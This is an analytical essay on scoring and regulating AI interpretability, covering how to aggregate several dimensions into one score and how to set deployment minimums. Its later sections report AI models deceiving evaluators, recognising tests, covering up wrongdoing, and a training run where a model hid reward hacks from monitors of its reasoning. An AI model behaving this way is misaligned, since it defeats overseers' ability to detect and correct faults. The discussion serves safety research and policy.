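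### Too few models, too closely related

Correlations across a handful of models are unreliable. For the five language models that Emmons and colleagues scored, the average legibility and coverage of the written reasoning correlate at 0.77, but the correlation falls to 0.04 without Qwen3, which scored lowest on both. The five models are therefore weak evidence of a shared cause. Adding models reduces the uncertainty slowly. If ten unrelated models gave a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.19 to 0.86. With a hundred models it would run from 0.34 to 0.63, still wide for a test that compares products of correlations.

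A hundred fine-tuned versions of one model provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated models. Models from one developer often share a design and training data, which can by itself make indicators correlate. Suppose two developers supply equal numbers of models, and one developer's models average two standard deviations higher on each of two indicators, where the standard deviation is measured among a single developer's models. The indicators then correlate at 0.5 overall, even if they are uncorrelated among each developer's models. The four measures that improved together as Guide Labs scaled up its models raise a similar problem, because more training compute may have improved each for a different reason.

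Data on interpretability tools can't fill the gap. The weak correlations Chanin found between metrics came from comparing sparse autoencoders, and such comparisons typically keep the language model fixed. They can therefore show whether the metrics agree about which autoencoder is better, but not whether a common property varies between language models.

Because of these weaknesses, the data can neither establish a common factor nor rule one out. But anyone who publishes a single interpretability score is claiming that interpretability is one property, and so has to provide evidence for it. Separate scores are safer until that evidence exists.

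Even a well-established factor might not predict what happens when developers change a model. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a latent variable can explain differences between people without acting inside any one of them. For instance, adults with large vocabularies may tend to be good at arithmetic, but learning new words won't make anyone better at it. Weinberger (2015) objected that any latent variable that is a cause must act within individuals. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), crediting this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models.

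The same could happen with AI models. Suppose existing models with clear explanations also tend to have faithful ones, so a regulator checks only clarity. A developer could then train its next model to produce clearer explanations that are no more faithful, and the regulator's check would not detect this.

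## Combining several dimensions into one score

A regulator who can license only one of two models may want a total score even if interpretability has several dimensions. Suppose inspectors grade the models on two ordinal scales, one for how well readers predict a model's answers and one for how easily engineers repair its faults. Model A gets a 4 for prediction and a 1 for repair, while model B gets a 2 for both. A has the higher mean, 2.5 against 2. But the grades only rank the models on each scale, so the inspectors could have written 3 wherever they wrote 2. B would then have the higher mean, 3 against 2.5, even though the inspectors had learned nothing new about either model.

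*Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (Marichal and Mesiar, 2009) surveys the rules that avoid such reversals. Which rules work depends on whether the dimensions share a scale. If a 2 for prediction means the same level as a 2 for repair, inspectors can compare the models by their worst, best or, with more dimensions, median grades. B's worst grade stays above A's under any relabelling that applies to both dimensions.

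If each dimension has its own scale, even comparing worst grades fails. Adding 10 to every repair grade gives A a 4 and an 11, and B a 2 and a 12, so A now has the better worst grade. On separate ordinal scales, a continuous rule whose ranking stays the same under every relabelling must either use only one dimension or give every model the same score.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Ratio scales carry more information, but sums of ratio-scale measurements can still depend on the units. Suppose auditors can explain 6 circuits a week in model A and 3 in model B, while engineers can repair 2 faults a week in A and 5 in B. The table shows how the totals change if we count either circuits or repairs over four weeks instead of one.

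| Units | Sum for A | Sum for B | Product for A | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both per week | 8 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Circuits per four weeks | 26 | 17 | 48 | 60 |
| Repairs per four weeks | 14 | 23 | 48 | 60 |

The sums give a tie, a win for A and a win for B. B's product is always 1.25 times A's, because changing a unit multiplies both products by the same number. Changing units also preserves the ratio between two models' scores for any score of the form xᵃyᵇ, since multiplying every x by r and every y by s multiplies every model's score by rᵃsᵇ.

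*Multidimensional Adjectives*, by the philosophers D'Ambrosio and Hedden, cites a theorem by Kai-Yuen Tsui and John Weymark for cases where every dimension has its own ratio scale and no score can be negative. In these cases, multiplying the scores, each raised to a fixed, non-negative power, is the only continuous way to produce a complete and transitive ranking that puts a model ahead of another when it is better on every dimension.

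Multiplying scores requires a true zero on every dimension, which inspectors' grades and Rasch model difficulties don't have. Negative scores are also a problem, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. A misleading explanation can make readers' predictions less accurate. If the scores are gains in accuracy on two kinds of question, a model with gains of −10 and −20 points gets the same product as a model with gains of 10 and 20.

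When scores are multiplied, a single zero makes the product zero. Designers of indexes sometimes avoid this by adding a constant to every score first, which can change the ranking. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which scores countries, uses geometric averages as a check on its results. The geometric average of two scores is the square root of their product. The index adds 50 to each score before averaging and subtracts 50 afterwards. A country with scores of 100 and 0 would get 36.6 and rank below a country with two scores of 40. With 100 instead of 50, it would get 41.4 and rank above that country.

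The score also depends on the choice of exponents. Equal exponents imply that doubling the rate of explanation is worth as much as doubling the rate of repair. A regulator who squared the number of circuits would put A ahead, 72 to 45.

### Dimensions in place of voters

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining voters' rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply the theorem to adjectives such as "healthy" by putting dimensions in the place of voters. For interpretability, each dimension ranks the models, and a rule turns these rankings into an overall one. The conditions are:

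- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Weak order*: the overall ranking is complete and transitive.
- *Weak Pareto*: a model that ranks above another on every dimension ranks above it overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each dimension.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no dimension gets its way every time it ranks one model above another.

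No rule meets all five if there are at least three models and two dimensions, and the dimensions provide only separate rankings.

The proof is short for two dimensions, such as the legibility and coverage of a model's written reasoning. Suppose A beats B on legibility, B beats A on coverage, and the rule ranks A at least as high as B. By independence, it must do so whenever A and B compare in this way. Now add a model C so that the order from best to worst is A, B, C on legibility and B, C, A on coverage. B beats C on both dimensions, so the rule ranks B above C and, by transitivity, A above C. The rule therefore follows legibility for this pair, even though C beats A on coverage. Repeating the argument with the models in other roles extends the result to every pair, which makes legibility a dictator. If the rule had instead ranked B at least as high as A, coverage would be the dictator.

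A weighted average avoids Arrow's conclusion because it uses the sizes of differences, which separate ordinal scales don't provide. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies Arrow's theorem to AI benchmarks and gives interpretability as an example of a criterion that is only ordinal and therefore unsuitable for averaging.

### When the scales differ in kind

The dimensions of interpretability probably aren't all measurable on the same type of scale, whereas voters' preferences plausibly are. Repair times are on a ratio scale, difficulties from a Rasch model are on an interval scale at best, and inspectors' grades are on an ordinal scale. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) examines a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixtures of scales. The paper discusses concepts such as democracy and welfare rather than interpretability,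 but the theorem would apply to any property whose dimensions have scales like these.

The theorem assumes at least three models and at least two groups of dimensions. All the dimensions in a group have the same type of scale, which may be ordinal, interval or ratio, and they may or may not be comparable with one another. Dimensions in different groups are never comparable. Hedden and Nebel state these conditions for a rule that gives a complete and transitive ranking:

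- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a ranking whatever scores the models have.
- *Pareto indifference*: models with the same score on every dimension tie overall.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the order of two models depends only on their own scores.
- *Weak Pareto*: a model with a higher score on every dimension ranks higher overall.
- *Continuity*: if one model ranks above another, small enough changes in their scores do not reverse the order.
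- *Informational invariance*: the ranking stays the same when somebody rescales each group's scores separately, in any way that the group's scale type allows.
- *No dictatorial group*: no group of dimensions settles the whole ranking by itself.

No rule satisfies all seven conditions. If a rule satisfies the others, one group of dimensions decides everything, and the remaining dimensions can't even break ties. If the dimensions in that group can't be compared with one another, a single dimension decides. A regulator who accepted the other conditions might therefore pay for tests of repair, prediction and faithfulness, and then have to ignore all but one.

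Suppose, for example, that the rule allows a trade-off, so that a model with grade 3 for prediction and 10 repairs a week ties with a model with grade 2 and 15 repairs. Since the grades are ordinal, inspectors may relabel 3 as 4 and leave 2 alone. By invariance, a model with grade 4 and 10 repairs must then also tie with the model with grade 2 and 15 repairs. By transitivity, it ties with the model with grade 3 and 10 repairs. Raising the grade from 3 to 4 at the same repair rate therefore doesn't change a model's rank.

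This example has no negative numbers, so excluding them doesn't solve the problem when one of the scales is ordinal. Excluding them does help if every dimension has a ratio scale, because the scores can then be multiplied together. The theorem also doesn't cover absolute scales. It would not apply to a percentage of correct predictions if only the percentage itself mattered, but it would apply if the percentage were used as an ordinal measure of how well people understand the model.

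### Giving up a condition

The simplest alternative to a single score is a partial order, which ranks one model above another only if it does at least as well on every dimension. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that this leaves far too many pairs unranked. Barez and colleagues' framework, for example, has five dimensions. If these were unrelated and there were no ties, one model would beat the other on all five in only one of every 16 comparisons, on average.

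Majority voting between dimensions ranks every pair, but the cycles it can produce also occur with real models. Gordienko and colleagues found one among three language models answering questions on formal logic:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues tried different sets of three measures and found cycles like this in 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

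They also show that some conditions rule out cycles. One is that the rankings are *single-peaked*, which means the models can be arranged in a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks models lower as they get further from it in either direction. For example, if models are arranged from small to large, interpretability and efficiency may be highest for small models, while accuracy peaks at a larger size. Majority voting then gives a complete and transitive ranking, provided the number of measures is odd. In their tests, voting between three measures of accuracy always gave a consistent ranking, while voting between one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency did so in 81% of cases.

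A regulator who needs only one model can sometimes choose one even when the ranking contains a cycle. Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking first for a model that beats every other one. If there is none, they recommend taking the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choosing from this shortlist by what matters most in the application. Of 80 datasets from another collection, 40 gave a consistent ranking, 21 more had an outright winner, and 18 of the other 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set. The method still gives each measure one vote, regardless of how important the measure is or how much the models differ on it.

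Another option is strict priority, which means giving up continuity. A regulator could rank models by how faithful their explanations are and use clarity only to break ties. But a model with a faithfulness of 0.901 would then rank above one with 0.900, however unclear the first model's explanations were. Hedden and Nebel find such priorities implausible for many concepts. They also describe rules in which priority alternates between groups of dimensions, but under these too, a tiny difference in one score can outweigh enormous differences in others.

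Ignoring small differences in faithfulness brings back cycles. Suppose A ties with B on faithfulness and B ties with C, but C beats A, as can happen in a semiorder. Suppose also that A is the clearest and C the least clear. Then A beats B on clarity, B beats C on clarity, and C beats A on faithfulness.

If dimensions could be compared directly, they could be combined in a weighted sum. According to D'Ambrosio and Hedden, weighted sums satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions if the dimensions have interval scales with comparable units, so that the size of a step on one dimension can be compared with the size of a step on another. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* (2004) reaches a related result about human welfare, that one dimension dominates when there is too little comparability across dimensions.

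Hedden and Nebel doubt that comparisons between different dimensions usually make sense, since it seems absurd to compare how courageous a person is with how honest they are. Percentages can hide this difficulty because ten points of prediction and ten points of coverage look equal. The two become comparable if both affect the same outcome, such as hours of staff time or expected harm. The combined score then measures that outcome, which may be what the regulator cares about anyway.

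The overall ranking could also depend on facts other than the dimensions of interpretability, such as what the model is used for. The philosopher Michael Morreau suggests that simplicity might matter more when scientists choose between theories in physics than in ecology. Similarly, ease of repair might deserve more weight in a medical model than in a spam filter. Hedden and Nebel reply that shifting weights are a sign of an overlooked, more basic dimension. Even if they are wrong, Morreau's suggestion doesn't help much here, because all the models competing for one medical use would share the same weights, and we would still have to decide how to combine each model's scores.

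The order of two models can also depend on which other models are in the comparison. Many benchmarks rank models by their average position across tasks or measures. This method works with any mixture of scales because it uses only order, but it violates independence. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on world history questions by their average position on accuracy, speed and brevity, and Claude 3 Opus came out ahead of GPT-3.5. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, slower than GPT-3.5 and faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus dropped a place on speed while GPT-3.5 did not, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead overall. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

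A rule might instead cover only combinations of scores that can occur. Hedden and Nebel answer that people often don't know in advance which combinations these are, and that a version of the theorem holds even for one fixed set of facts if the objects are varied enough. A regulator's ten models would not be varied enough, but a published rule also has to handle next year's models, whose scores nobody knows yet.

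### New labels and real changes

Hedden and Nebel prefer to give up invariance. The condition is attractive because a ranking shouldn't change when somebody switches from pounds to kilograms. But it treats a change of units and a change in the objects alike, because a list of numbers doesn't show which has occurred. If two people measure the same boxes and one records numbers twice as large as the other's, that person may have used half-inches instead of inches, or may believe that the boxes are twice as long, wide and tall.

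The example with grades contains the same confusion. Relabelling a 3 as a 4 should not change how easy a model is to predict. But in the argument, the model with a 4 is also easier to predict than the model with a 3, and the conclusion is that this improvement makes no difference. There is no improvement if the 4 is only a new label, and if it is a better grade, the harmlessness of relabelling is no reason to rank the two models equally.

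Hedden and Nebel distinguish a change of units from a real change by using a framework in which the rule combines the amounts themselves, such as 5 kilograms, instead of numbers such as 5. Switching from kilograms to pounds then has no effect, because the mass is the same. The invariance condition becomes a claim about real changes. For instance, if engineers became able to repair every model twice as fast and the grades for prediction stayed the same, the overall ranking would have to stay the same too. That requirement isn't obviously correct, since the gaps in repair rates would have doubled and might now outweigh the gaps in prediction.

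One could still argue for the condition on the grounds that nobody could tell apart two situations that differ only in this way, that they are not really different situations, or that rules satisfying the condition are simpler. Hedden and Nebel consider all of these claims much more contentious than the point about pounds and kilograms.

Without the invariance condition, many rules satisfy the other conditions. Hedden and Nebel illustrate this by assigning fixed numbers to the levels of an ordinal scale, choosing a fixed amount as the unit on each of the other scales, and adding everything up. For interpretability, such a rule could give one point for every 2 repairs engineers can make a week and some fixed number of points for each grade of readers' ability to predict the model. Suppose model A is graded "good" and allows 4 repairs a week, while model B is graded "fair" and allows 7.

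| | Points for poor, fair, good | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First regulator | 0, 1, 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 3.5 = 4.5 |
| Second regulator | 0, 2, 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 |

Neither total depends on units, because 2 repairs a week is the same rate as 8 every four weeks. The regulators disagree because the first considers the step from fair to good worth 4 extra repairs a week, and the second considers it worth 2.

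Hedden and Nebel defend no particular rule for settling disagreements like this. They consider the variety of possible rules an advantage and allow that it may be indeterminate which rule fits a given concept. Their argument still helps someone who has to choose weights, because it answers the objection that no sensible overall ranking could exist. It also suggests stating the choice as a trade-off that engineers and companies can dispute, such as "the step from fair to good is worth 4 repairs a week". A statement like "prediction has a weight of 0.3" means little without knowing how somebody turned the grades into numbers.

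The argument doesn't help find the right exchange rate. The worry about what people can tell apart is also more serious for a regulator than for a general theory of concepts. If inspectors can observe only the order of the grades, their observations can't justify scoring the grades 0, 1, 3 rather than 0, 2, 3. A company that lost a licence because of that choice could reasonably ask for another justification, such as evidence about the consequences of each grade.

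### A comparison can be vague

People say that one person is healthier than another without having a formula for health. D'Ambrosio and Hedden explain this by supposing that the context excludes some rules for combining the dimensions and leaves others *admissible*. "Suzy is healthier than Bill" is determinately true if it holds under every admissible rule, determinately false if it holds under none, and vague otherwise. An adjective with no admissible rules would be incoherent, and comparisons using an adjective with only one would be precise. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think that most adjectives with several dimensions probably have more than one admissible rule.

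The same account applies to "more interpretable". In an earlier example, model A scored 80% for prediction and 60% for coverage, while model B scored 70% and 66%. If a hospital is willing to take a weighted average of these percentages, A scores higher whenever prediction has a weight above 0.375. If the hospital considers any weight from 0.5 to 0.8 reasonable, A is determinately more interpretable for its purposes. If it also considers 0.3 reasonable, the comparison is vague.

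Regulators could publish a range of acceptable rules for combining the dimensions and act only when all of them rank two models the same way. This would usually rank more pairs of models than requiring one model to win on every dimension, because the range excludes extreme weights, but someone would still have to justify the choice of range.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden distinguish vagueness from a real gap in the ranking. They are sympathetic to the view that one of two models is always at least as interpretable as the other, even when it is indeterminate which. The distinction matters for what "interpretable" means, but in either case a regulator choosing between the models can't determine which is more interpretable.

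### How much the rule matters in practice

Research on AI benchmarks gives some idea of how often the choice of rule for combining scores changes a ranking. The usual rule is to take the mean. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) points out that this treats all the tasks' metrics as the same kind of quantity, and it proposes eight alternatives that use only the rankings on each task.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) tested how stable such rankings are. Their project *BenchBench* covers seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the model rankings differed from task to task within a benchmark, the more its overall ranking shifted after trivial changes.

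The rule for combining scores matters much less when the scores mostly agree. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how well language models handle long texts, combines three scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. A model that scores 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70, a geometric mean of 62 and a harmonic mean of 54, so it beats a model with three scores of 65 only on the arithmetic mean. But when *ATLAS* ranked 26 real models by each of the three means, no model moved by more than three places, and the arithmetic and geometric rankings each had a correlation of at least 0.995 with the harmonic ranking.

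Interpretability metrics probably resemble Zhang and Hardt's more diverse benchmarks. Chanin's rankings of sparse autoencoders by different metrics agreed only weakly. That result concerns tools rather than language models, but it gives no reason to expect the agreement that made the rule for combining scores unimportant for *ATLAS*. If interpretability metrics did agree that closely, the rule would hardly matter, but a regulator would also learn little more from the total than from any one metric.

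The rule also affects how easily a developer can game the ranking. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training to bring it to first place. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median number of tasks needed was 13 if the leaderboard used the mean score, 12 if it used the median score or majority voting, and 22 if it used the *mean win rate*, the average share of other models that a model beats. But without ties, mean win rate gives the same order as average position, so adding a weak model can reverse the order of two strong ones. A regulator might accept that instability if it expects developers to train for the test, but might not if the list of products it compares keeps changing.

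Whatever rule a regulator chooses, recalculating the ranking with other rules takes little work. The responsible AI index does this with several ways of rescaling and averaging. A disagreement between the rankings can help explain a model's position. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI, compares arithmetic and geometric means for this purpose. An organisation that ranks much higher on the arithmetic mean owes its position to strong scores that make up for a weak one. For an AI model, the weak score might be faithfulness, and the regulator would then have to decide whether clear explanations can make up for inaccurate ones.

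## Setting a minimum level for deployment

A ranking can show a regulator which of two models people understand better, but not whether they understand either one well enough for it to be licensed. The top model in a ranking may still be too opaque to release, or every model in it may be acceptable.

### Understanding as a condition of release

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that safety standards should test how well developers understand their models, as well as how the models behave. Hubinger was worried that a deceptive model could behave well in every test. Evaluators who rely on behaviour would then have to design tests that a capable model can't fool. Developers may avoid that problem if they prevent deception from arising in the first place. Hubinger therefore wanted developers to show what kind of model their training had produced and why, and evaluators to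 check the developers' reasons.

This would test a developer and a model together. A company that had studied a model for a year might pass, while another that had just bought a copy of the same model would fail.

Hubinger also wanted the required understanding to increase with a model's capabilities, which are easier to test than its intentions. On this view, a deceptive model would struggle to hide an ability from evaluators who trained it further on the relevant task, but could easily pretend to be well-meaning. Behavioural tests may therefore be enough to decide how well people must understand a model, even if the tests can't show that anyone does.

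Hubinger proposed no number and considered proving that a developer understands its model an open problem. One candidate test was causal scrubbing, which replaces the activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same. Hubinger objected that a useless explanation would pass, because claiming that every part of the model matters for every behaviour leaves nothing to replace. A minimum score on this test would therefore also need a limit on the size of the explanation.

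Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar ambition in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hopes that researchers will one day be able to give a model a "brain scan" that is likely to reveal a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. He expects such scans to become a key part of how developers test and deploy the most capable models. He writes that Anthropic's goal is to reach the point by 2027 where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems."

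But Amodei opposes requiring the scans by law at this stage, because it isn't clear what companies should have to do. He instead wants governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Outsiders could then compare companies' practices without anyone having to define how much understanding is enough.

### How developers use the evidence

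Many developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they will watch for and how they will respond. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes numbers for some capabilities. A model crosses one threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI doubles the rate of progress in AI, which Anthropic defines as making as much progress in one year as it would expect in two.

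That definition needs only an ordinal scale of capability, because the doubling applies to time, which has a ratio scale. Evaluators only have to judge whether models have reached after one year the level expected after two. A regulator could set a minimum for interpretability in the same way, for instance by requiring that auditors take no more than twice as long to trace a fault in a new model as in an old one.

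Anthropic's thresholds and planned mitigations include no such number for interpretability. The company plans regular alignment assessments, which examine a model's behaviour and tendencies, and says these will "meaningfully" incorporate research on the model's internal mechanisms. It recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that their models will not, for example, carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations or precautions would be enough. It also concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good assessment, and would like third parties to judge the arguments.

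As of May 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, also included assessments that draw on interpretability research, with a target date of 1 October. The goal did not specify how well a model had to be understood. In November, Cheng (2026) noted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that the roadmap no longer listed any goal for alignment. The assessments may have continued, since the July policy also commits to them.

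System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, show what researchers look for inside a model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes how researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, then examined how it behaved in situations designed to tempt it to misbehave. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected behavioural test results. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, suppressing that suspicion may reveal how it would otherwise act.

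Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a wider investigation, in which researchers monitored the model's internal activity during training and studied cases where it took destructive actions, covered up wrongdoing or seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, the sparse autoencoder they used had features with labels such as "avoiding suspicion" and "strategic manipulation". This evidence helps explain particular behaviours but doesn't produce an overall grade. Anthropic withheld the model from general release largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, not because of a low interpretability score.

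Some safety cases don't use evidence from a model's internals. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* tests whether models can work out how they are being deployed and get around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely can't succeed at *scheming* (knowingly and deceptively pursuing a goal that conflicts with the developer's), whatever its intentions. This argument no longer holds once models pass. Anthropic likewise expects early arguments against sabotage to rely heavily on what models can't do, and later ones to need evidence that models have no tendency to deceive. As in Hubinger's proposal, more capable models require more evidence, but people judge case by case whether there is enough.

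### A number or a reference model

Suppose a regulator set a minimum of 0.8 on an ordinal interpretability scale, and a model scored 0.85. Squaring every score would keep all the models in the same order but turn 0.85 into 0.72, so the model would fail. The claim that the model scores at least 0.8 is therefore meaningless in the technical sense, because its truth depends on which of many equally valid scales is used. It is still meaningful to say that the model is at least as interpretable as a reference model R. If R scored 0.80, squaring would turn its score into 0.64, and the model would still rank above it.

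A minimum interpretability score becomes meaningful once the regulator specifies the test. For example, the regulator could require that inspectors with a week's training predict at least 80% of the model's answers to a fixed set of 500 questions. This score is based on a count, so it has an absolute scale, but the minimum applies only to that test. The regulator would need separate evidence that 80% is enough, such as data on how many faults inspectors miss when they reach that score.

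Better tools also affect the two kinds of minimum differently. If a new tool helps inspectors predict every model more accurately, more models will reach 80%. A reference model retested with the new tool will score higher too, so that standard will rise. The fixed percentage makes more sense for a regulator who cares whether people understand a model well enough to use it safely, because better tools improve that understanding. A reference model is more useful for checking whether new designs are becoming harder to understand, provided the tool suits the new and reference models equally well.

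If interpretability gives only a partial order, two wordings of the rule that are equivalent in a complete ranking can give different results. A new model may be easier to predict than R but harder to repair, in which case neither ranks above the other. The model would fail a rule that required it to be "at least as interpretable as R" but pass one that required it to be "no less interpretable than R".

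The reference model also has to stay the same. If regulators compare each model with its predecessor and ignore differences too small to notice, as in a semiorder, ten successive declines of 0.02 could all pass, leaving the last model 0.2 below the first.

### A minimum that rises with capability

Hubinger's proposal needs a rule that links two scales. Suppose evaluators grade capability and understanding from 0 to 100, and a model's grade for understanding must be at least as high as its grade for capability. A model with 60 for capability and 65 for understanding passes. But if the capability scale is only ordinal, evaluators could replace every 60 with a 70, changing other grades as needed to keep the models in the same order, and this model would fail.

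A rule that names reference models avoids this problem:

| If a model is at least as capable as | People must understand it at least as well as |
|---|---|
| Model C | Model R |
| Model D, which is more capable than C | Model S, which people understand better than R |

Relabelling either scale doesn't change what this rule requires. But somebody has to choose the pairs, and neither ranking shows that S is the right match for D.

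A regulator could set minimum detection rates that keep expected harm constant across models. Suppose dangerous faults are equally common in models C and D, but a fault in D would do ten times as much damage. If the regulator lets inspectors miss 20% of the faults in C, it can let them miss only 2% of those in D, so the required detection rate rises from 80% to 98%. Rates of missed faults and amounts of damage both have ratio scales, so the calculation doesn't depend on arbitrary labels. It needs estimates of damage and detection rates, which may be little more than guesses for a new kind of model.

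Anthropic's policy already has a similar form, with a table that pairs capability thresholds with recommended precautions. For more dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends similar precautions "to a higher standard". This wording ranks the standards without quantifying them, although two reviewers could easily disagree about whether an argument meets the higher one.

A rising minimum could exclude more and more models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that several properties that let monitors catch AI systems misbehaving are weakening. If models become more capable and also harder to monitor, the level they reach will fall while the required minimum rises. A regulator would then have to hold models back or relax the rule.

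### Models close to the minimum

If a score has random error, some models that should fail will pass. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the score's standard deviation between runs is 0.019, about the same as for one of the sparse autoencoder metrics in Chanin's audit. A model whose true score is 0.02 below the minimum will then pass about 15% of the time, because it needs a random error of at least +0.02, or 0.02 / 0.019 ≈ 1.05 standard deviations.

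A developer who may repeat the test is more likely to pass. With three independent attempts, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, and with five it is more than half. A rule therefore has to limit the number of attempts or count all of them.

Regulators can reduce these errors by averaging several runs or by raising the pass mark above the true minimum. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation to 0.0095. Raising the pass mark by 0.031 gives a model exactly at the minimum about a 5% chance of passing on a single run. The table shows the chance of passing under each rule.

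| Model's true score | One run | Average of four runs | One run, pass mark raised by 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 below the minimum | 15% | 2% | under 1% |
| Exactly at the minimum | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.02 above the minimum | 85% | 98% | 28% |
| 0.04 above the minimum | 98% | over 99% | 68% |

The higher pass mark rejects nearly all models below the minimum, but also most of those only slightly above it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to release a poorly understood model than to delay an acceptable one. Combining the two methods lets more of the models slightly above the minimum pass. With four runs, raising the pass mark by only 0.016 gives the same 5%, and a model 0.02 above the minimum passes about two thirds of the time.

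Comparing a model with a reference model adds error, because the reference model's score also varies. If inspectors test each model once, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.019 ≈ 0.027, and a model truly 0.02 below the reference passes about 23% of the time. Testing the reference model many times would bring that rate back down to about 15%.

These calculations cover only errors that vary from run to run, and averaging can't correct a metric that measures the wrong property.

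### What an average leaves out

The average gives a feature that makes the model deceive its users the same weight as one that recognises the names of rivers. Suppose a model has 1,000 features that each score 0.85, and the deception feature becomes completely uninterpretable and drops to 0. The average falls by only 0.00085, less than a twentieth of the standard deviation of 0.019, so a regulator would almost certainly not notice the change.

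The average might not include the feature. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them. We could learn nothing about the rest from a high average over the known features.

Hubinger wanted evaluations of understanding to give guarantees about the worst case, because an explanation that works on average for a narrow range of inputs may not apply to the unusual situation in which a model causes a disaster. Overall measures of behaviour have a similar weakness. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far on essentially all available measures, but warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because the model was so capable.

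Requiring a minimum from every feature, rather than from the average, creates another problem because a model with no bad features can fail by chance. The lowest of 1,000 measurements will usually be low partly by chance. If every feature truly scores 0.85 and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.019, the lowest will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations below that, or roughly 0.79, so the model would usually fail a minimum of 0.8. Scores for single features often vary much more than this, which makes the problem worse.

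A regulator could instead name the mechanisms that matter, such as those involved in deception, and set a separate requirement for each. This avoids giving recall of river names the same weight as deception, but it protects only against dangers that someone has identified in advance. The regulator could check such a requirement by testing whether auditors can find named faults.

### When the score becomes a target

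A developer whose model needs a minimum score to be deployed has a reason to train for that score. *The Most Forbidden Technique* argues that developers should never train a model on the results of the techniques they use to find out what it is thinking. Such training would teach the model to hide its thinking from those techniques, and developers would lose the information when they most needed it.

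*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental example from a Google training run that penalized *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through a shortcut that doesn't solve the task. The penalty was meant for the model's solutions, but the system that applied it also had access to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them in its reasoning.

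Cheng quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. But terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it had greatly improved.

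Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 of them silent. If the 26% increase in signs of hacking means 26% more hacks, there would be 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silent. Silent hacks would have increased fourfold. Hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to 801, or about 10%, so the 61% fall in hacking-related terms would greatly overstate their decline.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty system had no access to the model's reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking roughly as often at the end as at the start. This comparison is the best evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline, although it comes from one small run that was not part of any released model's training.

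OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that including a monitor of a model's reasoning in the training reward can make the model more capable and better aligned if the optimisation is light. But a regulator that sets a minimum level gives developers a strong incentive to keep optimising until their model reaches it.

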